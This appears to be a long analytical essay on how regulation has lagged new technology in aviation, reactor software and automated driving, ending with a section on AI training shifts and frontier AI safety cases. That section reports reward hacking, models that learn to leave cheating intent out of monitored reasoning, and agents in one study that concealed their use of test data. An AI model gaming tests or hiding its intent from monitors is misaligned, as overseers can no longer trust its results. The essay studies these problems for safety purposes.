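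$$\frac{d}{v} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}.$$

The formula describes a car that keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car closes the gap by $0.35v$ during the delay and by a further $v^2/12$ while braking. Dividing the total by $v$ gives the right-hand side. If the other car is 30 km/h slower, $v$ is 8.33 m/s and the limit is $8.33/12 + 0.35 \approx 1.04$ seconds.

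| How much slower the other car is | Time to collision above which the car must avoid it | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m |
| 90 km/h | 2.43 s | 61 m |

Timing starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. If it cuts in closer or more suddenly, the regulation allows for an unavoidable collision, but the system may not switch itself off.

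The test works equally well for learned and hand-programmed systems. The assessor needs only the speeds, the distance and the outcome. A pass shows that detection, planning and braking worked together in time, whereas American brake tests cover only braking.

But the formula does not include the other vehicle's appearance. A network that reliably detects a saloon on a dry test track might miss a low trailer at dusk at the same speeds and distances. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 passes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters, but this result would apply only to encounters that resemble the tests. Retraining the network could invalidate even that result. The regulation requires the manufacturer to give the approved software an identification number, which an authority can use to check whether the software has changed, but not whether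 the new version is as good.

The regulation therefore adds other requirements to the track tests. It forbids any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the technical service must inspect the maker's approach to safety, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out. The amended version also includes testing on public roads.

### Germany removes the driver

Regulation 157 still requires somebody in the driver's seat. In July 2021, Germany changed its road traffic law to allow driverless vehicles within approved areas. A 2022 ordinance set out the technical and procedural details.

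In Germany, a company that wanted to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital would need two approvals. The federal motor transport authority would assess the shuttle, and the authority responsible under state law would assess the route. Assessing the route separately makes sense because the same shuttle might drive safely on an industrial estate but not on a street outside a school.

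The company would also need a technical supervisor, a person who can oversee the vehicle remotely. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and authorise manoeuvres, but does not steer or continuously monitor the road. If a broken-down lorry blocked the lane, for example, the shuttle could propose crossing a solid line to get round it and wait for the supervisor's permission.

In November 2022, the federal authority approved a driverless parking system from Mercedes-Benz and the supplier Bosch for one garage at Stuttgart airport. This was an early approval under this law, for a system much simpler than a shuttle.

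### The European Union's 2022 regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own rules for driverless vehicles. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking.

The Commission kept performance requirements and tests but considered them insufficient for something as complex as automated driving. The manufacturer must also document why the system is free of unreasonable risk, run a safety management system, and report how the vehicles perform in service. The authority assesses whether the manufacturer has considered the relevant scenarios, including critical ones such as low sun glaring into a camera, and whether its simulations are credible. The manufacturer must also deal with functional insufficiencies such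 as missed detections, a step that is voluntary in the United States.

The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is more definite than anything in UL 4600, but it still leaves room for argument. The maker sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data where they exist. Because the definition concerns overall risk, a vehicle might meet this standard while being more dangerous to cyclists than a human driver, if it were sufficiently safer for everyone else.

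This route allowed no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year across the Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). As a first step, the 2026 amendment lifted the limit for valet parking only. It took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

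The Commission added more fixed tests in return for allowing unlimited numbers of cars. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and testers place an object in its path behind a bend, in a parking space, and near the top and bottom of ramps. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, a size the maker specifies. The approval authority should examine this size closely, because if it accepts too large an object, it could approve a car that fails to detect a small child. Still, a list of tests can cover much of what might happen in a car park at walking or cycling speed, which it cannot do for city streets.

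### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two instruments because countries belong to different agreements:

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
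| Members include | European Union countries, Japan, Britain | United States, Canada, China |
| Do countries recognise each other's approvals? | Yes | No |

The technical requirements are the same, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the global technical regulation took about ten years to finalise.

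The forum's Japanese co-chair for the project explained that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the minutes). For a robotaxi, the maker would have to:

- show auditors that it has working procedures for finding and controlling hazards over the system's whole life;
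- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
- write a safety case arguing that the vehicle can perform the entire driving task without unreasonable risk; and
- record safety data, monitor the fleet after launch, and report the results.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody has crash statistics for competent and careful drivers alone. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance asking makers to explain how they apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One maker might compare its system with a mathematical model of a good driver while another lists the behaviour expected of one, and the two methods could give different results for the same car.

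Regulation 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty object. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185. Even once it takes effect, the regulation will not by itself allow a driverless vehicle onto public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

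### Driver assistance

None of this applies to Full Self-Driving as Tesla sells it to private customers, because the driver must supervise. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance, covers such systems. It took effect on 22 September 2024, almost four years after Tesla began offering Full Self-Driving to selected customers in the United States. A 2026 measure described by the Council of the European Union lets authorities grant EU approval to whole cars whose assistance systems comply with Regulation 171.

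If a system does something that existing regulations don't allow, the maker can ask for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's 2018 law on vehicle approval. The maker, rather than the regulator, has to show that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, while the Commission decides whether to authorise a full one. Other countries can choose to accept the provisional approval. This exemption process is similar to a special condition in aviation.

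### Too late, or too hard to judge?

Critics of type approval can argue that Europe has waited too long. The United States and China already had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by CTV News. If those cars crash as rarely as Waymo's seem to, Europeans have had avoidable crashes in each year of delay.

European approval rules are only partly to blame for the delay in automated driving. Germany has had a legal route since 2021 and the European Union since 2022, and the limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year would have been more than enough for a first service in several cities. A bigger obstacle may be that each country still decides where a vehicle may operate, even after the EU has approved it. Regulation 185 will not change that. The delay also let the drafters learn from American fleets, though people on American roads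 bore the risk.

The other charge, which seems more serious, is that authorities cannot competently judge the safety cases they ask for. Sizewell B's protection software was hard to assess even though its assessors had a specification to check it against, and nobody can write a full specification for a network that recognises pedestrians. The rules also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that assessors can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

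Mutual recognition makes weak assessment more dangerous. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether countries that only receive an approval would also have to meet the competence requirements for approval authorities. Britain answered that only countries that grant approvals would. This is sensible, since otherwise every country would need its own experts. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, and one lenient authority could let a poor system into dozens of countries.

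Monitoring in service should catch some of what the assessors miss. The European Commission has tested warning signs, such as the distance to the car ahead, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best of them would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. An indicator with this accuracy might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving. If one trip in 10,000 ended in a crash, it would flag about 2,000 harmless trips for every crash that occurred. Authorities could use it to notice that a fleet was getting worse after a software update, but could hardly use it to judge a single event.

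The next argument is also likely to be about updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through an audited management system, partly so that makers would not need a new approval each time they updated a model. Makers retrain networks too often for a full assessment every time, but under this proposal approval would depend even more on evidence about the process. Authorities could at least require makers to repeat the fixed tests, including the cut-in test, on every new version. A failure would be a clear reason to keep that version off the road, although a pass would not show that it was safe.

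## What the cases share and where they differ

The timing of the first general rule ranged from about 25 years after a technology's first use to before its first use. Some of the dates are approximate.

| Technology | First service use | First case-specific approval | First general rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire with envelope protection (Airbus A320) | Early 1988 | February 1988 | None for many features by 2006 | Over 18 years |
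| Highly automated flight decks | About 1982 | Each aircraft's type certificate | 2007 (European rule on crew error) | About 25 years |
| Object-oriented aircraft software | Limited use by about 2004 | Issue papers for single projects | 2011 (DO-178C supplement) | At least 7 years |
| Computerised reactor shutdown (Darlington) | About 1990 | 1990 | 1986 (IEC 880) | None: the standard came first |
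| One digital system replacing several analogue ones (Limerick) | After approval | January 2026 | 1993 (NRC policy) | None: the policy came 33 years before the approval |
| Level 2 driving (Tesla Autopilot, United States) | October 2015 | None required | None for driving performance by autumn 2026 | 11 years so far |
| Learned perception in cars | By 2017 | None required in the United States | 2024 (ISO/PAS 8800) | At least 7 years |
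| Driverless taxis (Waymo, Phoenix) | 2020 | No federal approval required | 2020 (UL 4600) | About zero |
| Level 3 motorway driving (Europe) | May 2022 | December 2021 | January 2021 (UN Regulation 157) | None: the rule came first |
| Learned functions in aircraft at Level C | None yet | None yet | Draft, due December 2026 | None so far |

The result depends heavily on the starting date. RTCA's first software guidelines appeared in 1982, six years before the A320 entered service but eight years after the A300B, which already carried a little software. Fly-by-wire also has several possible starting dates. Airbus' *Safety innovation #1* (2022) traces it to military aircraft and Concorde, and *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) lists Concorde in 1978 and an A300 in 1983 and 1985 before the A320. Counting from Concorde would increase the 18 years to at least 28. The A320 is still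 the better starting point because Concorde's system was analogue and the special conditions mostly dealt with what digital computers made possible.

The lag's end date is also uncertain. Driverless taxis have no lag because UL 4600 counts as a general standard, even though Waymo did not have to follow it.

The A320 also shows that a long lag need not leave the public unprotected. Authorities wrote special conditions for that aircraft and applied them during certification, so nobody flew on an unexamined design even though the general rules had not changed. In American reactors, the order was reversed. The NRC had a policy on software failure in 1993, and operators then put off digital protection systems for decades, partly because of that policy. Autopilot had neither a general rule nor an approval of the particular system. For public safety, the gap between first use and the first independent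 check is probably more informative than the lag.

### What broke and how people repaired it

| What broke | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | Nobody can write down everything that counts as a pedestrian | Limits on where the car may drive, a search for dangerous scenarios, a safety case |
| The test measure | The A320's computers prevent the stall that test pilots used to measure | A new definition of stalling speed in a special condition |
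| The independence of redundant parts | Every channel runs the same program | A diverse back-up, such as Sizewell B's wired system |
| The assumed human response | Boeing expected pilots to react to MCAS within about four seconds | A rule on crew error, and a duty to consider realistic reaction times |

Test measures were easiest to fix when people still agreed on what they wanted to measure. The FAA could redefine the stalling speed and scale the old margins to match. The DO-178C supplements similarly added tests for each version of a procedure in object-oriented programs. Nobody has found an equally accepted replacement for code coverage in neural networks, because their behavior depends mainly on learned weights, which code coverage doesn't test.

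The repairs in the table only work around the lack of a specification for learned perception, so much depends on whether an assessor can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Most of the changes that dealt with equipment came before any fatal accident, including the A320's special conditions, the inspection at Darlington, the back-up at Sizewell B, the NRC's policy and DO-178C. SOTIF is harder to place, because researchers criticised ISO 26262's narrow definition of a hazard a year before the Tempe crash, and ISO issued the first version of SOTIF a year after it.

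Changes that addressed how people operate the machines mostly followed deaths. Airbus altered the A320's descent display after Mont Sainte-Odile, the FAA set up its human factors team after Nagoya, Congress acted after the two 737 MAX crashes, and Tesla recalled Autopilot years after the first fatal crash. Regulation 157 is an exception, because its requirement that cars check that the driver is available was in place before the cars it covers went on sale in Europe, though several Tesla drivers had already died in the United States by then.

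One likely reason is that an engineer can find a shared program by looking at a diagram, but needs experiments with people to find out how a tired crew will read a display.

### Downer's account of reliable airliners

*What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* gives a more general explanation of why aviation copes with new technology. Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, begins with the limits of tests and models. If a system may fail only once in 10,000 hours, its designers have to understand everything that might happen to it in that time. Each tenfold increase in reliability requires them to anticipate conditions ten times as rare. Long before the target reaches one failure in a billion hours, some of the relevant conditions will be ones that nobody has thought to test.

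The main example in Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) is a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. According to Downer, Boeing had prepared thoroughly for a tear. Straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels to stop cracks from spreading, and the design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open safely. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks.

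But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The aircraft that failed was built in 1969, flew short routes through salty air, and had imperfectly bonded sheets that let water in. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined so suddenly that the straps could not contain them.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", which happens when a belief that engineers had good reason to hold turns out to be false. More testing would have helped only if somebody had known which conditions to reproduce. He expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. They are also likely to recur, because every aircraft of the type was designed on the same false belief. In 1954, investigators could not explain the loss of a de Havilland Comet, and four months later another broke up for the same reason. Metal fatigue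 had started at the corners of the square windows, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

Downer does not think redundancy solves this problem either. Even if the parts fail independently, some device has to recognise a failure and switch to the back-up. If engineers duplicate that device, they need another one to manage the pair. Eventually they have to rely on a single mechanism whose reliability no test can establish to the required level.

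By this reasoning, airliners should be less reliable than they are. Downer attributes part of their reliability to analysis and the rest to experience. Manufacturers kept much the same design for decades, over an enormous number of flight hours, and investigated and corrected what went wrong. The industry learned from near misses as well as crashes. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, discusses Carl Macrae's study of how airlines do this.

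The method depends on stability, because a lesson about one aircraft is useful for the next only if the two are alike. Manufacturers therefore delayed or gave up innovations that looked attractive. They were slow to replace aluminium with composites, since that meant abandoning decades of knowledge about how sheet metal ages. Downer doubts that regulators can enforce this restraint. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but cannot say exactly when a modification becomes a new design. The 737 MAX illustrates this problem well, although Downer attributes its crashes to avoidable design faults and does not excuse them as epistemic accidents.

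Downer (2024) concludes in *Rational Accidents* that these practices transfer to other dangerous technologies much less easily than people are led to believe. Reactors are too few and too varied to accumulate comparable experience. France's computerised protection systems had run for about 100 plant-years, or some 880,000 hours, by the mid-1990s. The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 (Boeing, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, 2026), which means they now match the French total in about four days. Airliners also became as safe as they are now only after hundreds of fatal accidents, and no country would let its nuclear industry learn that way.

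A shutdown system at Sizewell B does not need to be as reliable as an airliner, and testers can demonstrate the reliability it does need. This answers Downer's argument about a single system but not about the whole plant, because the plant's much stricter target depends on two systems failing independently, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that.

### Fly-by-wire as a counterexample

The A320 put computers between the pilot and the wing and let them block the pilot's commands. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) shows that aircraft of this kind have the best safety record of any, which suggests that stability is not what makes airliners safe.

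| Generation | First in service | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights, ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management systems | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (to 2025) |

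Airbus made the aircraft that flew 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its figures also leave out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it would make little difference. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights that year, so one more accident would add about 0.05 to the rate for 2025 and 0.005 to the ten-year average.

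A bigger problem is that generation 3 lumps together very different aircraft. Boeing gives rates for individual types over their whole time in service, counting accidents that killed someone on board and destroyed the aircraft:

| Type | Flight controls | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-300 to -500 | Conventional | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | Conventional | 0.08 |
| A320 family before the neo version | Fly-by-wire | 0.07 |

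The last two rates are based on 11 and 14 accidents, far too few to show a real difference between 0.07 and 0.08. So a later 737 with conventional controls has done about as well as the A320, and much better than earlier 737s. Accident rates also vary by airline. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights among its members in 2025 and 3.09 among other airlines. If better-run airlines tend to buy newer aircraft, some of the difference between aircraft generations is due to how the airlines are run.

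The best evidence that fly-by-wire itself helped is the drop in the kind of accident that envelope protection is meant to prevent. Airbus reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight were 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. The two sets of figures show that a large change did no detectable harm and probably did some good, though less than the threefold gap between generations suggests.

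Downer does consider large changes, including composites and Concorde, in a chapter of *Rational Accidents* that returns to design stability. He had earlier written that manufacturers adopted composites only after long hesitation. Fly-by-wire fits that pattern fairly well. Military aircraft had it first, and Airbus introduced it in stages and kept a mechanical back-up. Traverse, who helped to design the system, calls this approach "careful disruption".

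This answer could make the theory useless for deciding about the next change, because any change that went well can afterwards be called gradual, and any that went badly innovative. Downer concedes that innovativeness has no straightforward measure. He also notes that the sociologist Charles Perrow held the opposite view on materials and thought exotic new ones had helped make aircraft safer.

His argument is more convincing as a warning that experience with old technology may not carry over to new technology. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, similarly argues that new technology changes how accidents happen. Even a familiar design's record can stop being a reliable guide when somebody modifies the design. In November 2025, operators had to repair A320s before their next flight because of a problem with the elevator and aileron computers. One contributor to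 *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall? (2025)*, a discussion among safety engineers, found it astonishing that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

### Restraint or delay?

On one reading, lag protects the public. Regulators who wait can watch a technology in a few closely examined designs before they fix a rule for everyone, and a premature rule may be hard to undo. On the other reading, the wait withholds something safer. The accident rates give a rough idea of what that might cost. Generation 3 aircraft made 14.3 million flights in 2025. If fly-by-wire accounted for the whole difference between the generations, replacing them all would have prevented about

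$$14.3 \times (0.14 - 0.04) \approx 1.4$$

fatal accidents a year. If the true difference is nearer the 0.01 between the A320 and the later 737s, it would have prevented about one every seven years.

The A320 supports the first reading, because the lack of general rules did not ground any aircraft. The FAA could improve the conditions it set with each new Airbus, while passengers already had the technology. This kind of restraint makes more work for the regulator and leaves the manufacturer somewhat less certain, but it has few other drawbacks.

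American reactors give more support to the second, because keeping ageing analogue equipment had its own risks, though nobody knows how much safety the operators lost by keeping it. Aviation's slow revision of DO-178B did clearer harm, because it left developers little incentive to use formal methods that could have found faults.

Neither reading justifies the 25-year wait for the rule on crew error. Automated flight decks were already in service, so the wait did not delay the technology. It also led to little restraint, because evaluators kept approving confusing designs on the grounds that they had approved similar ones before.

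## Does the comparison carry over to changes in AI training?

The evaluators who kept approving confusing flight decks relied on precedent. An AI developer does much the same when it reuses a safety test that worked on its last model on one trained in a new way. A training shift is a change in training methods large enough to put earlier safety methods in doubt. There have been two such shifts for language models, the systems behind chatbots.

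### From predicting words to working alone

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network a vast amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. Perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th of $N$ words. A model that always gives the right word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

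A pretrained model only continues text, so if someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions. The first shift, tuning on human feedback, dealt with this. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores two points higher than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

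The second shift was to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task and writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, as it works. Training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Newer models also use tools and work on one task for a long time. Nobody has to read every attempt, but a model may learn to earn the mark in unintended ways, such as altering the tests its program was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking.

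### What can stop working

Perplexity suits pretraining, and OpenAI also wants to use it to set safety limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's leaders proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, defined by perplexity together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning and stay below a limit based on perplexity alone. The FAA could replace the A320's old stalling speed with a similar measure, but there is no agreed substitute for perplexity yet.

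Long tasks can also make short tests misleading. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step. It will do so in about 1% of ten-step tests, but over a task of 1,000 steps the chance is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes trouble of this kind with a model the company had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay is good evidence that the company repaired the known faults, but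 it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning also gave developers a new safety method, which a further change in training could take away. A monitor can read the chain of thought and look for signs that the model intends to cheat. But if training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave its intention out of the reasoning and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. It was obvious when code coverage failed on neural networks, but a monitor that reads misleading reasoning could go on producing reassuring results.

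### The case for expecting methods to carry over

Many safety tests do not depend on how developers trained the model. A tester needs only the request and the answer to find out whether a model complies with a disguised harmful request, much as the European cut-in test needs only speeds, a distance and an outcome. Each new stage of training has also built on the earlier ones instead of replacing them. If a method fails, AI systems may be able to help repair it.

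A study from August 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, another leading developer, and the University of California, Berkeley, supports that last point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix. These included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the experiment went as follows:

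1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agents trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on several safety tests and checked that it had not lost general ability.
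5. The agents looked at one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each safety test, the score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean would be

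$$\sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0} = 0.$$

An agent therefore could not do well by neglecting one of the tests.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the results on a test that the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat those ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because each researcher had one attempt of up to eight hours, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

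The study shows that agents can quickly fix a failure that people have already identified and can measure. It is weaker evidence about changes in training. A larger model differs from a model trained in a new way, which may fail in ways that no test covers, as happened at OpenAI. When the agents could optimise only one test, their improvements did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others concealed that they had used test data.

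*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research without such a score, people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe, even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because results are harder to judge in other research, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. But automated research helps least when a change in training has made it unclear what to measure.

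### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt the safety case to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means, the argument explains why the system meets that objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope specifies the model, its safeguards, who can use it and when the case expires. In the paper's example, the developer must write a new case once better prompting or further training has improved the model by more than a set amount.

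Their example also sets a numerical objective, a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. By the $3/T$ rule, showing this from experience would take 30 million years without such an event. Buhl also co-wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024), which avoids a numerical objective because nobody can reliably evaluate one at present.

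The template covers cyberattacks and rests on inability, the claim that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The developer first describes how the model might cause harm, for instance by letting an amateur work as effectively as a trained apprentice. The developer then chooses practice tasks that stand in for the real work and shows that the model does poorly on them. The weak point is the claim that the practice tasks represent the real work, which the developer needs to support with expert opinion or experiments with people.

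Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. For such a model, a developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it will behave well even though it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument, so developers of the most capable models have to rely on arguments that researchers understand less well.

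### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on a small fragment of that template. They used a method from Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, which asks for arguments whose conclusions follow logically from their premises. The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component:

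$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952.$$

A full safety case would be much larger. With 70 such components, each at 99.3% confidence, total confidence would fall to about 61%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims about what attackers will do. They consider it an open question whether practical methods will ever provide the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

They assumed that doubts about the components are independent. The assumption matters little in this structure, because the seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, and the total doubt cannot exceed that however closely the components are connected. It matters far more if several different arguments are used to support one claim, as they suggest doing. Two arguments that each deserve 90% confidence give 99% together if they fail independently, but may give little more than 90% if both depend on the same tests.

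Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them could repeatedly agree on a wrong figure.

### Looking for hazards systematically

A safety case can only address dangers that somebody has thought of. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way to identify hazards. In STPA, a method from aviation and other high-hazard industries, engineers list the commands that people and machines give one another and ask how each one could cause harm.

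Suppose the command is to pause a training run after a safety alert. STPA prompts the engineers to consider four cases:

- Nobody pauses the run.
- Somebody pauses it when continuing would have been safer, perhaps because a safety repair was under way.
- The pause comes too late.
- The run restarts before anyone has found the cause.

No component has to break for any of these to happen, so the method suits problems like mode confusion. Mylius applied it to a published AI safety case and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. That was an exercise on paper. The evidence from practice comes from ordinary software, where two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Knowing about those defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The method takes little enough work to be worth trying, but it still relies on engineers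 to imagine the harm.

### What the AI researchers left out

Safety engineers have objected that AI researchers borrowed the safety case as a document without most of the work behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in older industries a safety case begins early in development and continues until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions throughout their design and not just because they pass tests at the end.

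A safety case that began earlier could influence how the model is trained. Before adopting a new method, a developer might ask whether it will make the model's reasoning harder to monitor and, if so, choose a different one. After training, the developer can only report the problem and try to work around it. Ontario Hydro learned at its Darlington nuclear plant how expensive it is to show that software is safe after it has been written.

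Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the cyber template. The template claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack and cites evidence for this, but gives no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because the evidence is about monitoring for attacks and responding to them, which at best shows that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, not that there is no risk of one.

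The AI researchers can reply that they never claimed to have a complete method. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case could inform the decision to begin training, and Goemans and colleagues say that a full case for a frontier model is not yet feasible. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that the traditional methods are insufficient on their own because they rely on specifications and stable designs, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it.

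The critics still have the stronger argument. An engineer can keep a list of hazards, and review it before each stage of training, without a full specification. Without that work, a safety case can become a paper exercise, like the one for the Nimrod.

### Safety cases before training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to what the critics wanted. Companies would write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Companies would also record where they used a model's output to train or grade other models, so that they could undo the effects if the first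 model turned out to be misaligned.

The proposal covers only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would greatly improve on existing practice.

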